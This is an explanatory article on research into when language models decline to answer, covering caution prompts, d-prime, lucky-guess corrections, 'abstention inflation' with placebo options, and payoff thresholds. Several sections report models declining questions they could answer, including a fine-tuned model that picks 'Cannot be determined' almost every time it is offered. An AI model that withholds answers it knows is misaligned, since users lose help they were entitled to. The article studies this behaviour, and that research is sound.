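# Does a language model that declines to answer after a cautious prompt lack confidence, or is it following the wording?

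## Abstention, confidence and what a cautious instruction can change

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It will often answer a factual question fluently even when it has not learned the fact. Developers would rather it declined to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. How often a model abstains depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt. Models say "I don't know" more often when the prompt warns them against mistakes or says they may decline, and researchers disagree about what these additional abstentions mean.

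Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, give a sample question from their test set: who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010? The question could be put to a model in three ways. In the first, the model must choose between Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The second adds "I don't know" as a fifth option, without comment. The third keeps the fifth option and adds a warning. Kumaran and colleagues warned models to be very careful, since "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", and ended with "It's better to be safe than sorry."

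Suppose the model picks Sugeno in the plain version and "I don't know" when the warning is added. The warning gives no information about who won the prize, and the model is unchanged. The two responses leave open whether the model had learned the answer.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7% of Kumaran and colleagues' 1,000 questions right when it had to choose among the four options. With the fifth option, to decline, and the warning added, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered only 30.0% correctly. So it answered at least 337 questions correctly under the first wording but not the second. That comparison changes both the options and the warning. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) isolates the effect of the warning by including an option to decline from the start, then adding a warning about the consequences of error, and then a harsher one. In the paper's printed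 example, GPT-4 picks a wrong answer without a warning and switches to the option scored as correct under either warning.

### What the terms cover

Abstention is declining to answer, by saying "I don't know", choosing an "Unknown" option or leaving a blank. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also counts partial abstention, where a model states that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. A caution prompt is an instruction that warns against error or invites the model to decline when unsure.

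Declines are easy to count when the model has to pick a numbered option, but harder to count in free text. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used another language model to grade replies and found that 12.7% declined openly in their first sentence, while a further 7.7% declined without announcing it. For three of the four model families, nearly every decline was unannounced, and a search for phrases like "I abstain" would have missed these.

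Confidence is the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers usually measure it from the probabilities the model gives the possible answers. Kumaran and colleagues took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 just before the model answered, then used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale them so that they matched actual success rates more closely. They did this in the plain version, which had no option to decline, so that the warning could not affect the measurement.

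The threshold is the confidence below which the model declines. In practice, the model becomes gradually less likely to decline as its confidence rises. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's declines under the warning and found that the model declined half the time at a confidence of about 77%. Each extra ten points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by roughly twelve points.

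Forced-answer accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the prompt offers no way to decline. GPT-4o's forced-answer accuracy on these questions was the 63.7% given above. Forcing an answer is the only direct way for researchers to see what the model would have said to a question it declined.

### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

A model may decline because it has low confidence in any one answer, or because it classifies the question as unanswerable, meaning that the question has no determinate answer or rests on a false assumption. In the 2024 preprint of their survey, Wen and colleagues included this distinction in a rule for when a system should decline. It should do so if the question's answerability or the model's confidence in its answer falls below a separate cut-off for each, or if the exchange fails a test of human values such as safety. The Rosenblatt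 question has an answer, so the relevant test is the model's confidence.

Confidence is poor at detecting unanswerable questions, at least in small models. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how well output confidence separated questions a model got right, questions it got wrong and questions with no answer, using five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, confidence separated right from wrong answers at 0.64 to 0.84, depending on the model, but answerable from unanswerable questions at only 0.54 to 0.67. On real questions from Reddit users, some of which rested on false assumptions, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones.

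Caution prompts often don't distinguish between two reasons to abstain, being unsure of the answer and believing that no option is correct. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses separate instructions for them, "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" in one condition and "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN" in another. Kumaran and colleagues' warning relies on the possibility that no option is correct, although all their questions had a correct option. A model that took the warning literally might abstain because it had begun to doubt that the question had a correct option, even if its assessment of the four names hadn't changed.

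It also matters whether the questions a model declines can be answered. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) gave models questions about images and made roughly half of them unanswerable by masking or blurring the image or rewriting the question. Given a severe warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, declined 21.6% of all questions, up from 0.5%. Its accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 60.7% to 59.7%, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 1.2% to 41.7%, so most of the new declines were correct. GPT-4o's declines could not be correct in that sense, because every question it declined had an answer on the list.

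### Which questions a model declines, and how many

Two measurements in this literature are easy to confuse. The first is whether confidence predicts which questions a model declines under a single wording, and the second is how much changing the wording affects whether the model declines those same questions.

GPT-4o's confidence under the plain prompt predicted which questions it would decline under a single wording of the cautious prompt. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or of the question's surface features.

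Moon's experiment is the best current example of how a change in wording affects declining. Twelve versions of small open models answered the same 500 factual questions under a rule that told them to decline if their chance of being right was below 75%. On average, they declined 20% of the time. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated bar from 50% to 90% should have increased declining, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point. Even without the rule, the added line raised declining from 4% to 54%.

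Wording can change how often a model declines to answer even when it doesn't mention caution. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), where models answered from search results, a user who insisted on a claim raised one model's rate of declining by 41.3 points, with the evidence held fixed. A confident earlier turn from the assistant lowered another model's rate by 31.9 points. The paper acknowledges that the insistent user asks the model to confirm a claim, so a model that says it cannot do so may be answering a different request.

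Confidence and prompt wording can both strongly affect whether a model declines to answer. Suppose a model declines the 20 questions out of 100 it is least confident about under one prompt, and the 91 it is least confident about under another. Confidence perfectly predicts which questions it declines under each prompt, but the change in wording makes it decline 71 more. So a strong relation between confidence and declining under one prompt doesn't show what effect a change of prompt had, and confidence may still play a part when the number of declined questions jumps between prompts. In a real experiment, it would help to know whether the additional declined questions were the next least confident ones or a random draw from the rest.

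### Discrimination

Some measure of how well a model chooses what to decline is needed, and it should not reward or punish the model for declining a lot. The standard one comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people detecting faint signals in noise. Sort the questions by the forced-answer run into those the model would get right and those it would get wrong. Then

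d-prime = z(share declined among would-be-wrong answers) − z(share declined among would-be-right answers)

The function z turns a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve's area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. With this conversion, d-prime stays the same wherever the threshold falls, provided that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. In that case, d-prime is the distance between the two peaks in units of that width.

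An invented example shows a difference that d-prime measures and the overall rate of declining does not. A model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly. Each of two caution prompts leads it to decline 250 of them.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, of the 700 it would get right | 70 (10%) | 175 (25%) |
| Declined, of the 300 it would get wrong | 180 (60%) | 75 (25%) |
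| Accuracy on the 750 it answers | 84% | 70% |
| d-prime | about 1.5 | 0 |

Under prompt A, d-prime is z(60%) − z(10%), or 0.25 + 1.28, which is about 1.5. Under prompt B, the model's choice of 250 questions to decline is no more selective than a random draw, and its accuracy on the rest equals its forced-answer accuracy. A sterner prompt might lead the model to decline 210 of the questions it would have answered correctly and 253 of those it would have answered incorrectly. It would then decline 46% of all questions, and its accuracy on the rest would rise to 91%, but d-prime would still be about 1.5 because the model would be more cautious without being any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

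*How to measure metacognition*, a psychology methods paper, gives the same formula for people who rate their confidence as high or low after each answer. If an answer is treated as "high" and a decline as "low", the two versions produce the same number.

Signal detection theory also has a measure of overall readiness to respond, the criterion, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. When the response is declining, a higher criterion means the model is less ready to decline. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should refrain from acting, the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76 between two generations of DeepSeek's models, while d-prime hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32. A single accuracy figure can hide such differences. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two small models that were almost equally accurate at judging when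 to call a software tool, although one rarely called it and the other called it most of the time. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes from its own experiments that a model has no single fixed criterion, because the prompt helps to set it.

Good discrimination is also different from good calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. That person discriminates perfectly but is very overconfident. They also point out that discrimination depends on skill at the task itself, so a gap between two models may reflect only a difference in ability. Comparing two prompts on the same model and questions largely avoids this problem.

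D-prime can't be calculated directly if a model declines none or all of the questions in a group, because z is then infinite. Researchers therefore adjust the counts, commonly by adding half a case to each count and one to each total. D-prime also assumes equal widths, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all 42 conditions of a test on three small open models. When the widths are unequal, d-prime can change slightly as the threshold moves, even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

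Confidence predicted when GPT-4o declined, but its declines were not very good at picking out errors. If its preferred options had stayed the same under the warning, its totals suggest it would have declined about 63% of the questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly and 53% of those it would have answered correctly, for a d-prime near 0.3. This estimate is rough because the preferred option changed on 18% of questions, but it fits the modest rise in accuracy on the questions the model still answered, from 63.7% to 69.1%.

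### Lucky guesses

All of this treats "would be right" as a sign that the model knows the answer, which is too generous. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The usual correction supposes that it knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest. Its accuracy p is then k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

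In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) took true-or-false questions that models had declined when "Unknown" was an option and asked them again without it. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models could have answered the first time. Corrected for guessing between two options, 66% corresponds to a k of 0.32, which would mean the models knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. That is still a lot of unused knowledge, but only about half of what the raw figure suggests.

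Survey researchers use the term "floaters" for people who answer a question when it offers no "don't know" option but decline when it does. For models, it is convenient to apply the term to the question instead. Every question in Ling and colleagues' second run was a floater for the model concerned, and the model got some of them right by luck.

Lucky guesses also lower d-prime. If the questions under prompt A had four options, forced-answer accuracy of 70% would give a k of 0.6, meaning that the model knows 600 answers and guesses at the other 400, getting 100 right. It declined 60% of the questions it would have guessed wrong. If it declined the same share of those it would have guessed right, they account for 60 of the 70 questions it declined but would have answered correctly, and it knew the answers to only the other 10. Measured against what the model knows rather than what it would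 get right, d-prime would be about 2.4 instead of 1.5.

The formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that models guess evenly among the options, and they seldom do. A model can rule out Golden Gate, for example, without knowing about the Rosenblatt Award. If GPT-4o could always discard one of the four options, its 63.7% would imply a k of 0.46, rather than the 0.52 implied by even guessing among all four. Asking the forced question several times with the options in a different order helps to identify lucky guesses, because a model that is guessing is unlikely to pick the right option every time.

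There are three main views of why a cautious prompt makes a model decline more often. The first is that the extra declines reflect uncertainty the model already had, and that without the prompt it would have guessed. The second is that the model is following the wording, so a warning or an explicit option to decline produces "I don't know" whether or not the model is confident. The third is that the prompt raises the level of confidence required to answer, so the model declines some questions it would otherwise have answered, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

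## The view that models decline because the prompt offers a way out

The best evidence that wording alone can produce "I don't know" comes from experiments whose prompts contain no warning. Ling and colleagues took questions with definite answers and added "Unknown" as an option. Models then declined many questions that they had answered correctly without it, an effect the researchers call *Abstention Inflation*. In their view, training has taught models to imitate the form of abstention, so models decline when offered a way out, whether or not they are uncertain. They accept that some declines are genuine but argue that many are the result of this imitation.

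The large effects came from logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Puzzles in one set, FLD, take up to 20 steps of deduction and use odd sentences such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness", so general knowledge doesn't help. The other set, FOLIO, uses ordinary English and shorter chains of reasoning. Ling and colleagues drew 500 puzzles from each, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. For comparison, they drew 500 four-option questions from each of four other sets: ARC (science), MMLU (57 subjects), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and LogiQA (reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams).

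Three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answered everything with and without "Unknown" on offer. On the logic puzzles, the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, from 79.4%, and the models declined 34.5% of the puzzles. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model declined more than 7.4% of any set. GPT-5.4-nano showed the largest effect:

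| Question set | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD with lettered options | 61.9% | 27.4% | 63.1% |
| FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO with lettered options | 84.2% | 71.6% | 21.8% |
| ARC | 93.8% | 94.0% | 1.0% |
| MedQA | 82.8% | 79.9% | 2.5% |
| MMLU | 76.1% | 75.5% | 2.4% |
| LogiQA | 50.6% | 50.2% | 5.6% |

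In the lettered versions, A stood for True, B for False and C for Unknown. The letters hardly changed how often models declined, so the lettered layout does not explain why models rarely declined the multiple-choice questions.

The figures may not apply to the public versions of the three models, which most people use. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that runs them on its own hardware, and they warn that the models perform very differently there.

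### Two meanings of "Unknown"

GPT-5.4-nano got half of the LogiQA questions wrong but declined only 5.6% of them. If uncertainty were enough to make it decline, it should have declined far more. It should also have declined more if being given the option were enough.

A difference between the prompts may explain the gap. For the multiple-choice questions, Ling and colleagues only added a fifth option. For the logic puzzles, adding the option also meant rewriting the instruction, which changed from asking whether the FLD conclusion was true or false to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts".

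In a logic puzzle, "Unknown" can be a correct answer. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a re-examination of the FOLIO data, gives the dataset's three original labels: True if the premises entail the conclusion, False if they contradict it, and Unknown if neither can be established. Answering "Unknown" to a puzzle therefore means that the premises leave the conclusion open. For about 2% of FOLIO items, this is defensible even against the official answer, which depends on background knowledge that the premises leave out. On a medical exam question, by contrast, "Unknown" means only that the model can't determine which option is right.

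The instruction for the lettered puzzles still included "undetermined", so the results don't separate the effect of the option from that of the new instruction. A cleaner test would add "Unknown" to the puzzle labels while still asking only whether the conclusion is true or false.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of offering an option to decline varies widely between models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with "I abstain from answering" among the options. When the right answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, three Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. These rates also show that a multiple-choice format doesn't prevent declining. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised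 abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so most abstentions had little to do with whether a right answer was available.

Wilcox and colleagues' totals imply that, on questions with a right answer available, Astra was right on about 92% of those it chose to answer and Terra on about 52%. Declining the questions it was likely to get wrong would give Astra this lead, but it may also know more about the Arctic. When the questions it declined are included, Astra got only about 34% right, fewer than Terra. Wilcox and colleagues didn't run the questions without the option to abstain, which would have shown how many answers Astra was withholding, and no expert checked the questions.

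Models can also ignore a way out. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* removed the right answers from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain", presented as a safety-critical choice. Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. *FOLIO* (2022), which introduced the puzzle set and now includes results for GPT-4, found that models given all three labels leaned towards "True".

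### Replacing the word

Ling and colleagues tested whether the meaning of "Unknown" mattered by replacing it. Two synonyms, "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", made no significant difference for any model on either set of puzzles. They then used "Triangular" and "Cerulean" (a shade of blue) as placebo options, meaning extra choices with no relevant meaning. If a placebo option draws as many responses as "Unknown", models may be choosing "Unknown" because an extra option is available, regardless of what it means.

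The models chose the random words almost as often as "Unknown", and the share of puzzles they declined changed by 2.5 points on average and never by more than 6.2. "Triangular" made up over 30% of the answers on FLD and 14% to 21% on FOLIO. "Cerulean" drew slightly but reliably fewer responses than "Unknown" in two of the six combinations of model and puzzle set. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option causes the declines regardless of its content.

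I don't know what "Cerulean" would mean on a blank form, but on this one its meaning was easy to work out.

The instruction was still to say whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, but the labels were True, False and Cerulean, so by elimination "Cerulean" had to mean "undetermined". One model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty."

The swap shows that models don't need the literal word "Unknown", but not that they would choose an option they had attached no meaning to. A harder test would offer "Unknown" and "Cerulean" side by side. If models will choose any extra option, they should choose each word some of the time, but if the meaning matters, they should choose "Unknown" nearly every time they decline.

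### How many answers the models knew

When the models had to choose between True and False on the puzzles they had declined, they got about 66% right. After correcting for lucky guesses, that means they could solve about 32% of them. Across all the puzzles they got 79.4% right, or about 59% after the same correction. If the models had taken the way out regardless of difficulty, they would have done about as well on the declined puzzles as on the rest. They did much worse, so they were mostly declining the harder puzzles.

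The correction also changes the meaning of the overall decline rates. Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano's result on FLD "the clearest single case against the genuine-uncertainty hypothesis", because it declined more puzzles (69.4%) than it had answered correctly without the option to decline (61.9%). But a model would also score 61.9% on a two-way choice if it solved 24% of the puzzles and guessed at random on the other 76%. By that measure, it declined slightly fewer puzzles than it would have guessed on. When it had to answer the puzzles it had declined, it got 52.5% right, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

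The other combinations look similar:

| Model and puzzle set | Right without "Unknown" | Implied share guessed | Declined with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 47% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 32% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 26% | 19.4% |
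| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 24% | 15.4% |

In every row, the model declined no more puzzles than it would have guessed at, so the number of declines is no evidence of inflation. The better evidence is that the models declined some puzzles they would not have guessed at. If they had declined only those they would have guessed at, they would have scored about 50% on the second attempt.

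However, the 66% may overstate what the models knew. Ling and colleagues asked again within the same conversation, urged the models to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes", and added that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This ruled out "undetermined" and let the models try again with their earlier reasoning in view, so they may have solved some puzzles only on the second attempt. Ling and colleagues describe 32% as a strict lower bound on the share of declines that were unnecessary, but the second attempt and extra help could have raised that figure.

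The original runs point to a lower number. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the models declined 34.5% of the puzzles. If their other answers stayed the same, the models had originally answered about 57% of the declined puzzles correctly, which corresponds to knowing only 15% of those answers. Both percentages would be higher if the option to decline also led the models to correct some of their other answers.

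On the same assumption, the models declined about 25% of the puzzles they would have got right and 71% of those they would have got wrong, which gives a d-prime of about 1.2. Using the 66% from the second attempt instead gives about 0.7. Both values are well above the roughly 0.3 for GPT-4o under a warning, although the tasks are very different. Pooling models and puzzle sets can distort d-prime, but on the first assumption it ranges from about 0.5 to 1.4 across the six combinations of model and puzzle set.

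### Missed proofs

On logic puzzles, a model can decline when an answer exists simply because it looks for a proof, doesn't find one and concludes that there isn't one. In an example from Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano proved in five steps that Kendra is presidential when only True and False were available. When "Unknown" was also available, it stopped after observing that no fact states that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, although this follows from other facts. Ling and colleagues think the option cut the search short. That is plausible, but the model still had not found the answer when it declined.

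Their other printed example is less convincing. The conclusion is "Jack is a thing and an iPhone", and the official answer is False, because the premises make Jack human and say he is either a human or a phone. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that the premises don't entail that Jack is an iPhone, then answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues think the reasoning reached the right verdict and the final answer contradicted it. But a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises may be false or undetermined, and the model never ruled out that Jack was a phone.

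With two labels, a model whose reasoning ends in "this doesn't follow" will naturally answer False. When a third label is added, it fits that reasoning better than False does. If models often switched from False to the third label for this reason, puzzles with false conclusions would make up more than half of the declines. A model could then score above 50% on the second attempt by answering False every time, without proving anything.

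The models' own explanations are also consistent with missed proofs. When Ling and colleagues asked whether they had declined because the puzzle was too difficult or because it was objectively unanswerable, the models chose "unanswerable" 94.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle set. Ling and colleagues see this as models denying an ability they have. But "Unknown" already meant that the facts didn't determine the answer, so choosing "unanswerable" largely repeated the original reply, as a model that had overlooked a proof would also do.

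If many declines happen because the model overlooks a proof, more checking should reduce declines even when "Unknown" is still an option. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) found such a reduction on 204 FOLIO puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without written reasoning, chose "Unknown" for 75.5% of them. A procedure that checks verdicts for consistency lowered that share by 16.7 percentage points and raised accuracy by 6.8 points. For GPT-5.2, "Unknown" answers fell by 3.4 points and accuracy rose by 4.4.

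Ling and colleagues also gave the models 300 puzzles from each set for which "Unknown" was the right answer. The models chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% for puzzles that had a true or false answer. So the models were responding to the premises as well as to the option, though they made many mistakes.

### Signs of a learned habit

Models declined more often as puzzles needed more steps, with a correlation of 0.32, but decline rates could exceed 20% even on puzzles of one to three steps. Difficulty alone does not easily explain these declines, because models that solve most of the longer puzzles should rarely miss such short proofs. A learned readiness to choose "Unknown" would explain them better.

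The declines were also stable. When Ling and colleagues asked models three more times about puzzles they had declined, the models declined 66.1% of them all three times. That figure would have been 8.2% if each model had declined independently at its average rate. Moving "Unknown" to first or second place in the list changed the decline rate by about four percentage points at most, and raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, changed it by no more than 7.4 points. These checks rule out random noise and a preference for the last option. They don't support habit over uncertainty as the explanation, because a model that can't solve a puzzle will often fail again on the next try.

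The effects of training provide better evidence. Ling and colleagues compared the base version of Google's Gemma 4, trained only to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version, trained further to respond to requests, at four model sizes. At the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning made the models both more accurate and more likely to decline. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with roughly one extra point of unnecessary declines. Ling and colleagues suggest that the training examples reward "I don't know" equally when a question has no answer and when it is merely hard, so the model learns that declining is acceptable whenever an answer takes some work. They find further support in the models' written reasoning and in the later layers of an open model.

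At the two larger sizes, the gap between how often the base and instruction-tuned models declined nearly closed. Larger instruction-tuned models declined less, which may be because they are more selective about when they decline or because they miss fewer proofs. Larger base models declined more, which instruction tuning can't explain.

### Training a model to take the way out

The strongest independent support comes from an experiment that deliberately trained models to choose an "unknown" option. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on ordinary instructions mixed with examples whose correct reply was the letter of that option. These examples made up 1% to 7% of the training data. Rath then tested the fine-tuned models on 2,376 answerable four-option science questions.

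Without an option to decline, the model trained on the most such examples got 75% right, almost the same as the original model's 76%. When Rath added "Cannot be determined" as a fifth option, the trained model chose it for 95.4% of the questions, and its accuracy fell to 4%. The original model chose it for 14%. Corrected for guessing, the trained model's 75% score means it knew about two-thirds of the answers, so it must have declined at least 62% of all the questions despite knowing the answer. Rath describes the learned rule as "if an abstention option is offered, choose it".

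The habit depended on the form of the training, since examples in mixed formats, at 5% of the data, did not produce it. Rath also found that an even smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, chose the extra option for 93.4% of a harder set of science questions without any added training, and attributes this to the effect Ling and colleagues describe. But adding the option lowered that model's accuracy by only 23 points. Because it answered just 6.6% of the questions when it could decline, its accuracy without the option can't have been more than about 30%. Guessing would give 25%, so declining could have hidden very little knowledge.

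Ordinary fine-tuning can have a milder form of this effect. After training on general instructions with almost no examples of declining, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini chose the option to decline on 20.1% of the harder science questions, up from 3.5%. Offering the option now lowered accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2 before the training, so about two-thirds of the additional declines replaced right answers. The same training made SmolLM2-1.7B slightly less likely to decline.

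## The view that caution moves the threshold and leaves knowledge unchanged

A model can reasonably decline a question it would probably get right if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. On the third view, a caution prompt raises the confidence the model requires before it answers. The model then withholds more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### When it pays to decline

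Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has confidence c in its best answer, giving that answer earns on average

c − L(1 − c)

This is more than nothing when c(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

c > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. The table applies it to a model that is 60% sure Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award.

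| Cost of a mistake (L) | Best threshold | Average score for naming Sugeno |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The model should name Sugeno if the penalty for a mistake is one point and decline if the penalty is three, although it is 60% sure in both cases.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting this rule into the instructions of the tests that developers use to compare models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds some level t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula is the same rule solved for the penalty, L. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) In most existing tests, L is zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked mark each answer right or wrong and give no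 credit for "I don't know", so a guess can never score lower than declining.

Training a model to do well on such tests encourages it to guess by default, and a warning may signal that mistakes are now penalized. "It's better to be safe than sorry" doesn't specify the penalty, L, so the model has to supply a value. Under that warning, GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%, which would be the best threshold if each mistake lost 3.3 points.

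### More declining, same discrimination

If caution only moves the threshold, d-prime should stay about the same while the number of declines changes. Some early figures fit this. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation on 900 questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. The researchers made half the questions unanswerable by replacing the right option with a wrong one. D-prime can then compare the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of answerable ones it declines.

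GPT-4 Turbo declined 20% of the questions without a warning, 34% with one and about 46% with a harsher one. Its d-prime, calculated from the published rates, was 0.97, 0.97 and roughly 0.8. Mixtral 8x22b, an open model, declined 20% without a warning and 53% with the first one, but its d-prime changed little, from 0.57 to 0.62. Mixtral then declined less with the harsher warning, about 43%, which is odd if it was judging how serious a mistake would be from the tone of the prompt.

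In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which every question has an answer. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them obscure, and told the model to add a best guess whenever it said "I don't know", so that every declined question also had a forced answer. In their full prompt, also called I-CALM, they asked the model to state its confidence, announced the scoring (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining), and listed five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

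The first three rows below add these parts step by step for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The last row uses a separate prompt that tells the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. That prompt has no points, principles or request for confidence.

| Prompt | Declined | Wrong answers declined | Right answers declined | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, points for right and wrong answers | 15% | 25% | 4% | 1.1 |
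| The same, plus 0.4 points for declining | 31% | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
| The same, plus five principles (I-CALM) | 44% | 64% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Plain "I don't know" instruction | 71% | 88% | 53% | 1.1 |

The rate of declining rose almost fivefold, while d-prime barely changed. Accuracy stayed between 44% and 49% when best guesses were counted, so the prompts didn't add or remove much knowledge. This is the clearest support for the threshold view in the experiments on wording. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set, GPT-5 mini declined 26% of questions under I-CALM and 84% under the plain instruction, and d-prime was just under 0.4 both times. Those two d-prime values are rough because the model got only about one question in eight right on this set.

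Zong and colleagues conclude instead that each added part makes declining better targeted. Their evidence is that the share of wrong answers declined minus the share of right answers declined rises from 0.21 to 0.38 and then to 0.44. But that difference depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. It is small when a model declines almost nothing or almost everything, and largest in between. With a d-prime of 1.2 and bell curves of equal width, it can't exceed about 0.45. GPT-5 mini started with a lenient threshold, and I-CALM moved it close to the point where the difference is largest. The plain instruction moved it past that point, and the difference fell to 0.35.

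Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is not a clear counterexample, even though its d-prime on PopQA was 0.9 under the plain instruction and 1.2 under I-CALM. It declined about 30% of the questions under both prompts. If I-CALM had helped it choose which questions to decline, its accuracy on the ones it answered should have risen, but that accuracy was nearly the same (67.5% and 67.8%). The d-prime gap comes from the model's best guesses on the questions it declined. These were right about 31% of the time after the plain instruction and 22% after I-CALM, and worse guesses make the declines look better justified. The model gave each guess in the same reply as "I don't know", so the prompt could affect both. A separate run that forces an answer under neutral wording would avoid this problem.

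Meta's Llama-3-8B is harder to fit to the threshold view. It got about 31% of the PopQA questions right when the prompt didn't mention declining, but said "I don't know" to 99.8% of them when given the plain instruction. Its threshold may have risen above its confidence in nearly every answer, or it may have just repeated the phrase from the prompt. It gave too few answers to show whether it was selecting which questions to decline. Under I-CALM, it declined 55% of questions with a d-prime of 1.3, so it could discriminate when the wording was different.

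The request to state confidence also had a large effect of its own. When Zong and colleagues removed it from I-CALM but kept the points and principles, the share of questions GPT-5 mini declined rose from 44% to 75%, even though the penalty for a mistake was the same.

### Whether the size of the penalty matters

A model that accounts for the penalty for wrong answers should decline more often as that penalty grows. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs and without the five principles. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong answer loses L and declining earns g, the best confidence threshold for answering is (L + g)/(R + L), which is 70% for their usual scheme.

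| Right | Wrong | Declining | Best threshold | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 25% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 31% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 31% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | decline everything | about 57% |

Making the penalty for a mistake a hundred times as large had no visible effect. When "I don't know" scored forty times as much as a right answer, the model still answered more than two-fifths of the questions. Smaller changes also had little effect. Under the full I-CALM prompt, raising the reward for declining from 0.2 to 0.8 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 60% to 90%, but the model still declined only 39% to 44% of the time.

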